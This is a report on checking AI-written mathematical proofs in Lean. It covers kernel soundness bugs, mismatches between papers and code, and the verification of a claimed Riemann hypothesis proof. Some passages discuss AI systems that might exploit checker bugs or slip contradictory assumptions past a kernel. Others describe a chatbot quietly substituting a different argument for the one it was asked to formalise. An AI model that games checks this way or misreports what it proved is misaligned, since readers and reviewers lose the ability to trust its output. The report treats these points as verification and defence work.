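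His point about design is strong, since the bug was in the kind of bookkeeping that a smaller kernel avoids. His point about independent checkers was out of date within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reported on 1 August that it had found several and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these bugs to publish a false theorem, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first misses. An honest proof is very unlikely to hit bugs in two separate programs by accident, but an attacker can look for such a pair of bugs, and Kumar's file shows that one existed.

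Some users suggested removing metaprogramming from Lean. De Moura replied that an attacker could get round such a ban by writing the stored proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three defences against kernel bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification (mathematically proving the program correct). Testing helps least, because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developers never considered. Carneiro's own checker is a reimplementation, and he is also proving it correct. But he had copied its treatment of new types from the official kernel, so it had the same bug in July. His proof had not yet reached that part, and de Moura thinks it would have exposed the bug when it did.

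As a shortcut, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner asked Claude on 30 July to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. His later checker, con-leche, avoids this slowness because a single proof covers the program itself, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

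The proof translates Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes a member of the set for its type. A contradiction becomes the empty set, so it has no proof because that set has no members. The theorem is that such a translation exists for every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. If a programming mistake let con-leche accept a proof of a contradiction, the theorem would be false.

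The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The theorem also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked its proof. This is less circular than it sounds, because a bug in that kernel would matter here only if the proof about con-leche happened to rely on it, and other checkers can test that proof too.

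A fault in the software that turns con-leche's code into a working program could make its answers wrong. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. Lean's and Rust's tools are unlikely to share the same fault.

Since October 2026, Lean has included both, along with nanoda and Carneiro's checker. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all of them and the official kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and many people used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura admits that the current way of running outside checkers does not scale to the largest AI-written projects. One of these has more than 50 million lines,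 and people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

### Do AI systems exploit these bugs?

Buzzard reports that some people dismiss Lean checks of AI-written proofs altogether, because a system trained to get proofs past the kernel might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. The Lean Language Reference treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with the comparator.

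Recent models can find such bugs. Besides Selsam's search, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credit him and say that the bug did not affect the comparator. Trail of Bits found the mismatch behind its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

There is much less evidence that models exploit bugs without being asked to. Rute wrote in December 2025 that cases of AI using Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look good had "been rare so far". A year later, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made it look as if an agent had been sneaky.

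His observation has limits, because a successful exploit would look like any other proof until somebody ran a better checker on it. But the July bugs could only be reached through metaprogramming, which a reviewer can search for. Once developers fix a bug, anyone can also recheck old proofs with the new version, and a proof that relied on the bug will fail. An AI company that publishes its code therefore risks having an exploit discovered at any later date.

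A model can also cheat in easier ways than finding a kernel bug. Rute mentions placing contradictory assumptions before a theorem. A theorem that assumes x is both greater and less than 1 is true whatever it concludes, so every kernel, including those in later versions of Lean, will rightly accept its proof. Someone has to read the statement to notice the contradiction.

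## Does a machine-checked theorem show that the written paper is right?

If a formal statement correctly expresses the theorem and several kernels accept its proof, the theorem is true. But mathematicians learn the argument from the written paper, and the Lean code may contain a different one.

AI systems now write much of that code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls autoformalisation, in which an AI system reads a paper and outputs a formal proof, a practical reality. In September 2025 people still had to guide a system from the start-up Math Inc. whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem, which describes how common the primes are. By March 2026 the company had autoformalised a proof of the densest way to pack balls in 24 dimensions. The first version of that formal proof was about as long as Hales's own formal proof of the Kepler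 conjecture.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time if a suitable force acts on the fluid. The next day, Cook (2026) pointed out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the company had posted a Lean proof alongside the readable one. Readers could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper.

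### Finding a proof and translating a text

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks, both called autoformalisation. In the first, someone has already written the correct formal statement, and the AI system has to find any proof that Lean accepts, with the written proof as a guide. In the second, the system has to translate the text so that every definition, statement and argument in the code means what it means in the paper. A system can succeed at the first task even if the written proof is invalid.

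Their smallest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which relies on factoring p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative for these x. Both steps fail at x = 0, where p(x) is 1 but the product is −1 because x − 1 is negative. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor can be negative for these x.

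A Lean proof of this kind is short:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)^2 * (x+1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` checks the factorisation by multiplying it out. If the factors in that line are wrong, `ring` fails and the code doesn't compile, so Lean would have caught the mistake if the chatbot had translated the proof faithfully.

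Nothing required the chatbot to do so. In a typical system, the AI drafts code and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can finish only by finding a different one.

A Lean proof can also skip a step of a correct written proof. A symmetric matrix is a square grid of numbers that equals its mirror image across the diagonal, and its trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a proof that the trace of A × A is at least 0 for any symmetric matrix A. The proof changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal becomes 0, which leaves a sum of squares. ChatGPT's Lean proof skipped this step, because the trace of A × A is already the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 2, 3, it is 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18. Both proofs are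 valid, but the Lean proof doesn't check that changing coordinates leaves the trace unchanged, which the written proof relies on.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

Bastounis and colleagues took two estimates from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and compared them with the closest Lean code. Neither matched.

One estimate concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known periodic function of two variables, N is the derivative in one fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean code proves a weaker estimate, which uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

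The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers k, and the more derivatives F has, the faster the waves shrink as k grows. To find φ, one divides each wave by a number that may be as small as about 1/|k|, which can make the wave larger by a factor of about |k|. In two dimensions, the sum is finite if the terms shrink like any power of 1/|k| above 2. With four extra derivatives, they still shrink like 1/|k|³. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth derivative. The written step is short enough to check by hand, and it is valid given the paper's bound on the divisor. So the stronger estimate appears to be right, although Lean has not checked it.

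The other estimate helps prove that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. It bounds an integral, over a region of size R, that involves the pressure and the difference between the two velocities. In the paper, the bound depends on R and on how large the difference is, while in the Lean code it also depends on how sharply the difference varies. The paper cites a 1970 textbook for a property of an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier property of the same operation, but needs an extra derivative. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

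They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. Hales and his colleagues likewise declined to say that their formal proof had verified the published proof of the Kepler conjecture. OpenAI's repository offers formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, but that wording does not necessarily mean that the code follows the papers' arguments.

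A correct formal proof at least shows that the paper's conclusion is true, so Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they write that it "does not say anything about" the written proof. It may also show more, depending on whether the AI could have found the formal proof without the paper. For the cubic it obviously could, but research papers are harder. *LeanMarathon* describes a system of AI agents that formalised a paper on an Erdős–Graham problem. An earlier version, in which one of the main agents could not see the written proof, produced 12,910 lines with 26 uses of `sorry`. The later version, which gave that agent the proof, finished in 8,513 lines with none. The developers also changed another setting, so the written proof may not explain the whole improvement. Still, if an AI system can formalise a theorem only with the paper's help, the paper's plan is probably sound, though any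 single lemma may be wrong.

A wrong lemma can do damage even if the main theorem is true, because mathematicians cite lemmas too. Anyone who quotes OpenAI's four-derivative estimate relies on a statement that Lean has not checked. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not count himself as knowing a result until he has studied the argument and convinced himself, and for that he needs a correct written proof.

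### Code that leaves out the main theorem

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code does prove the theorem that the company announced. By Buzzard's count, about 38 papers, or 13 per cent of those with Lean code, have code that does not prove the announced result. In one of them, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture for rings of every dimension and characteristic, but the code proves only a corollary, which Buzzard, in Xena, calls an impressive achievement in itself. theHigherGeometer believes that OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's about describing shapes algebraically, has the same gap. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published its papers before some of the formalisations were finished.

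In other cases, the code covers only the main result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports on six papers that OpenAI dated 4 December. They concern spaces with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, so calculus works differently on them. A single such space disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean has accepted a proof that one exists. OpenAI also claims that there are infinitely many, but the code does not cover that claim, so readers who want to rely on it still have to check the written proof.

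### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook whose author lists infinitely many polynomials and picks one, p. The author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

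The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. Lean code for this remark can still compile, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code then sets n to 0 and r to 1, and proves the identity for a number that the textbook never defined.

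A faithful translator must therefore work out whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if the polynomials have at least nine x-variables, no program can do this for every polynomial on the list. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers is just as hard. The translator must decide whether at least one of infinitely many values of n gives an equation with no solution, which is harder still. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would get some of these cases wrong. Longer chains of "for every" and "there exists" make the problem harder without limit. Bastounis and colleagues call this "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem on a scale that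 ranks problems by how many successive limits a computation would need to reach the answer.

The theorem is correct, but it is about a translator that must give the right answer for every polynomial on an infinite list. A real paper contains finitely many definitions, and its author normally proves that an object exists before using it, so the AI only has to translate that proof. If the proof is missing, an AI system can ask for it, as a referee would. It can also use Mathlib's `Nat.find`, which picks the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular programs halt, even though no procedure can decide this for every program. The limit applies to any fixed procedure, including one that human referees might follow, so it isn't specific to AI.

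The result also depends on treating a sentence about a nonexistent n as untranslatable. One could instead translate it as "if n exists, then the identity holds", which is true for every polynomial. That version drops the textbook author's assumption that n exists, so whether it is faithful is debatable. None of this explains the Navier–Stokes mismatches, because the difference between four extra derivatives and five is unambiguous.

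A project at Meta is better evidence that faithful translation is hard in practice. In the spring of 2026 its researchers announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, which Hales lists among the year's milestones. Users of Lean's chat forum soon found problems. Meta had reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material and concluded that the system had proved exactly what Mathlib already contained. Each examined only a small part of the project, so their findings may not hold for all 26 books. But Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful, and those models had missed the errors.

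### When a mismatch exposes a mistake

The same mismatches can help an author if somebody records them. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests that mathematicians who are unsure of their written proof should formalise it and see whether the argument fails.

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released a collection of Lean versions of existing papers, including a 2018 paper by Noam Zeilberger, who works on logic and the theory of programming languages. Zeilberger (2026) reports that formalising the paper turned up a faulty step in the proof of one lemma, along with an easy fix. The lemma is true, and he thinks the referees read the passage a little too quickly because they believed it. He has some complaints about the quality of the code but calls this kind of project "undeniably useful".

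According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, Gemini 4 formalised about 28,000 papers for Google DeepMind's collection *Formal Papers*, and 1,109 of the records (4 per cent) carry the label "refuted key results". When Gemini could not prove its translation of a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check it. For instance, several theorems in a paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a certain function reaches its minimum, but a function can approach 0 without reaching it, as 1/x does when x grows. Gemini gave a counterexample of this kind, added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems.

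A label in this collection does not prove that the paper is wrong, because Gemini may have mistranslated the statement and then refuted its own version. DeepMind warns of this, and its website says that the match between papers and code still needs "human verification". AI agents reviewed the translations, and DeepMind had not yet contacted the papers' authors. Nobody knows how many of the 1,109 labels point to real errors.

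### Keeping the code and the paper together

The most direct remedy is to have Lean check a paper's intermediate statements as well as its main theorem. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes a system, Trellis, that does this. Trellis writes Lean versions of the paper's target statements and the definitions they need, submits them for human review, and then freezes them. AI agents cannot change a frozen statement without reopening the review, and a separate program that they can't reach compiles the code. If OpenAI had frozen its four-derivative estimate in this way, its system could not have replaced it with a five-derivative one. Freezing the wrong factorisation of the cubic would have exposed the mistake at once. Freezing more statements forces the code to follow the paper more closely, but somebody has to read every one of them.

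Authors are the best people to do this, because they know what each lemma is supposed to mean. Taylor uses full autoformalisation as a quick check that a theorem is correct. To examine an argument more closely, he prefers "semi-autoformalisation", in which the AI writes the code but a person guides the definitions and statements. A differential equations paper of more than 100 pages typically has five or six nearly independent parts, and he uses formal proofs of such parts as checkpoints. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have now verified their own papers in Lean.

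An AI-written paper has no author who can say what a lemma was supposed to mean, so its readers have to compare the code with the text. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich built HumanLean for this after researchers found that some of OpenAI's code did not match its papers. According to 新智元, HumanLean uses AI to trace the theorems and assumptions behind a proof and point out where the code and the text differ. It may miss some differences, as Meta's AI judges did, but readers can check the ones it reports. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about their two Navier–Stokes estimates, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes, and they confirmed each one by hand.

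Another option is to discard the written proof and have an AI turn the Lean proof into prose. Sothanaphan's paper on Erdős problem 728 was written this way. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody must then check that the new prose matches the code, which is the same problem in reverse. This is true, but the argument being translated is known to be valid, so any mistake must come from the translation. Few people would attempt this with a proof as long as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

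## How was the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. He published no paper with it, which ruled out any mismatch between paper and code but left mathematicians without a written argument to read. At first they could judge the proof only by running programs on it and reading the few lines that state the theorem.

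### Zeros and primes

The Riemann zeta function starts as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is about 1.645. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler rewrote it as a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for each prime p, which is why a sum over all whole numbers contains information about primes. The input s can be a complex number a + bi, whose real part is a. The sum approaches a finite value only if the real part is above 1, but in 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1.

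The extended function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. All the other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the lowest one above the real axis is near 1/2 + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line in the complex plane. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Riemann as calling this "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very probable), but he did not prove it.

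The zeros determine the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x. Near a large number t, about one number in log t is prime, so the estimate adds up 1/log t over all t up to x. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. A zero with real part a can cause errors of roughly xᵃ. If every a is 1/2, the error below a trillion is at most about 1.1 million, by a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld derived from the hypothesis in 1976. OpenAI's October theorem allows real parts up to 7/8, so it limits the error only to something like 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes.

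The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends the claim to relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. These give each term of the sum a weight that depends on the remainder when the term's number is divided by a fixed number. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of division by 4, where remainder 1 gets +1, remainder 3 gets −1 and even numbers get 0, so the sum becomes 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ and so on. The generalised hypothesis limits how unevenly primes can be spread across the remainders. Some mathematicians use the name for a claim about a broader family of functions, which Alpöge's proof does not cover.

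### Seventeen million lines and a four-page note

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's had 175,187 files, about 17 million lines of code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments. That is longer than Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and less than half as long as Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. He drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. In the four-page note he posted with the code, he admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

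The release came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of that timing, and the dispute does not affect the checks.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work using Claude with OpenAI's October release, where most results came from a single prompt. The note's timeline for the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the model as internal. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the search that led to the proof, though they can repeat every check of it.

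The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Alpöge traces his argument to a method of Stepanov's, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that limits how many solutions an equation can have over a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 3)² has at 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then N is at most d/m, so a larger m gives a tighter limit.

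A polynomial vanishes twice at a point if both it and its derivative are 0 there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so it is unclear what repeated vanishing could mean for them. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts. Number theorists study highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. For a sum over the primes up to x, the chain has about √x links, or roughly 100 for primes up to 10,000.

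Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components. The proof first takes a weighted total over the primes, subtracts its expected value, and shows that the difference stays below a power of x only slightly above the square root throughout certain ranges of x. Each range runs from some Y to Y^1.5 (from 10,000 to 1,000,000, for instance), and there are such ranges beyond any given number. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push the difference over this bound, so no such zero exists. A long-known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2, because a zero with real part 0.3, for example, would have a mirror image with real part 0.7.

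According to Naskręcki, the difficulty is in the first bound. Tao's initial impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with automorphic forms.

### The machine checks

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the first checks and posted the results as they came in. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times for 20 November:

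| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 | No errors |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | about 18:17 | All accepted |
| nanoda on the exported proof | 19:05 | Accepted |
| con-leche on the exported proof | 21:19 | Accepted |
| con-leche's comparison of the theorems with the challenge file | 21:19 | All five match |
| Carneiro's checker, file by file | about 21:55 | All accepted |
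| The comparator, and Lean's own kernels on the exported proof | Still running at 22:05 | None yet |

The first step was to compile the code, because the other checks use its output. This takes about 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay's (2026) report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Maier adds that one of these builds ran in a sandbox without network access, so the code could not have fetched anything from outside.

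Volunteers wrote a challenge file that contains the five statements and imports only Mathlib. Con-leche and the comparator both confirmed that Alpöge's theorems match it. A doctored copy of Mathlib could still have changed what those statements mean, so Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files he had used with the official ones and found them byte-for-byte identical.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's servers, starting from Alpöge's published archive. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that they all finished without errors on 21 November. All 175,187 files compiled. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file on replay, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the five theorems depend on.

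Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks. The proof was also written with Claude, but the verdicts come from the checkers, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can run them.

Independent checkers mattered more for this proof than for most. Some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip the checks Lean normally makes before passing work to the kernel, so the kernel is the only safeguard. Only code that also skipped those checks could reach the kernel bug that Ramana Kumar exploited in July. Volunteers ran checkers written in C# and Java, in addition to nanoda, con-leche and Carneiro's checker, and Jay reports that these accepted the whole proof too.

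Some runs stopped without a verdict. The version of con-leche that came with Lean 4.36 could not finish because it did not support one kind of type definition in the proof. The latest development version did, and accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Carneiro's checker reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland had raised the limit. Breitner had only just created con-leche when the proof came out, and writes that a few things had to go right for it to be ready.

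Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. This leaves out the formal statement, which people still have to read to confirm that it expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

### Reading the statement

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in a paper from the year before the proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). They could not have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. It is one line long, and each part can be read separately:

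| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is 0 at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to see what each is for. Without the third line the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version of the statement didn't exclude s = 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal statement would have been false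 regardless of where the zeta function's actual zeros lie. Since the value isn't 0, Lean can prove that the versions with and without the condition are equivalent.

A further result gives some protection against a mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ × n × log log n, where γ is about 0.577. The inequality fails at 5,040 itself, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to prove Robin's inequality in Lean, and that the result passed a full run of the comparator. Readers who distrust the formal definition of the zeta function can instead check the statement of this theorem, which needs only divisors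 and logarithms.

Fewer people have read the statement of the generalised hypothesis. Alpöge's release contains its own statements for Dirichlet L-functions, and two of them cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Without that restriction, both would be false. Dropping the even numbers from the zeta function's sum gives (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s), which is one of the L-functions, and its first factor is 0 at about 9.06i, a point with real part 0. The restriction excludes none of the zeros the hypothesis concerns, because mathematicians have known since the 1890s that those zeros all have real part strictly between 0 and 1.

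### The certification of 21 November

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct" in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered yes to the four questions that Buzzard had set out on Xena nine days earlier: experts had vetted the statement, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking a major proof usually takes months. Referees spent four years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

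The communities may have been slightly early in naming Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. According to Maier, that run had produced no result by the morning of 22 November. This gap was small because the official kernel had by then accepted every compiled file on replay, and several other checkers had accepted the export.

They certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Naru News noted on 26 November that the generalised version still had no such endorsement, although Sutherland and Rubinstein had put all five theorems through the same machine checks. The only possible doubt about the generalised version is therefore whether its statements are right, and anyone who knows some number theory and a little Lean can read those in about twenty lines.

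### Turning the code into an argument

Four days after the release, Buzzard told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Mathematicians had begun trying to find out on the day the code appeared.

Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. A first version of 164 pages appeared on 21 November and a second, of 265 pages, a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from theorems in the literature. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, without proving the bound itself, and indicates what it takes from the Lean code. Readers can follow how the proof ends, but they must trust Lean for the hard part and trust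 that the thirteen hypotheses match what the code proves. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress.

Other volunteers tried to shrink the code and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it, while the rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything the main theorems do not use removed at most 8 per cent, and Jay reports that the trimmed version never compiled.

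On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released *grh-lean*, a complete rewrite that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, making it less than half a per cent as long as the original and about a seventh as long as Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. A more readable edition, with documentation, has about 300,000 lines. Once Mathlib is compiled, the compact edition compiles in one or two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, so many more mathematicians can repeat the check at home.

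Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition on 26 November. The comparator matched all five theorems to the challenge file, and six kernels accepted the proof after five hours: two versions of Lean's own, nanoda, Carneiro's checker, con-leche and con-ron. The unfinished run on the original then mattered much less, because a second formal proof of the theorem had passed every test. A small uncertainty remains because the two releases use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions differ, so he has not formally established that the statements are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland's tests of the individual conditions gave the same results with both versions.

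Jay estimates that a written version of the compact proof would need fewer than 1,300 pages, based on the original's ratio of 250,000 pages to 14.7 million lines. The estimate is very rough, because the same ratio gives about 5,100 pages for the readable edition, which proves the same theorems, and Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to use as few lines as possible.

Tao expects the proof to take some time to digest, though he thinks it helps that there is a human author to ask. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and he plans a proper write-up and talks. By early December other number theorists were lecturing on it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that a talk by Thorne in Cambridge packed the lecture theatre.

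### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) attributes it to Alessandro Masullo and describes it as "all human, with no AI". The draft is 940 pages long, and Masullo said it reflects twelve years of effort, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Brian Conrad, a number theorist whose judgement Vakil trusts, had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to enough people before announcing it. Alpöge's release led Vakil to publish the draft as it stood, and he asked people to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

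About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the proof using various AI models. The update, which Torres quotes, doesn't establish how serious the problems are, and AI models sometimes report errors that aren't there. Williams wrote on 24 November that mathematicians were still working through the draft.

If the problems are real, they are in Masullo's argument and not its conclusion, which Alpöge had already proved. That earlier proof also makes the draft harder to test by formalising it. A Lean proof of Masullo's main theorem could import Sernau's 76,000 lines, so only Lean versions of his intermediate lemmas would test his argument.

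## How are claims checked in machine learning theory and applied mathematics?

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about numbers, so once the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified Alpöge's proof, there was nothing left to test outside mathematics. Machine learning theory and applied mathematics also produce theorems, but people usually want them to apply to a training run, a fluid or a computer. Lean can confirm that such a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether the assumptions hold for the real system, which normally takes measurements.

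### How the two fields use each other

Machine learning theorists try to explain why training a neural network works. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and large networks have billions of them. During training, a program measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce this error, called the loss. Theorists use optimisation to work out whether the loss will fall, approximation theory to work out which functions a network of a given size can represent, and probability to work out whether a network that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones.

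Applied mathematicians use neural networks to solve partial differential equations. These equations describe air flow, heat and waves by relating how a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. A standard solver divides space into a grid and steps forward in time. A network can learn to imitate such a solver from examples of its output. Alternatively, researchers can train a network to minimize a loss that measures how far its output is from satisfying the equation. Solving the equation then relies on the training methods that theorists study.

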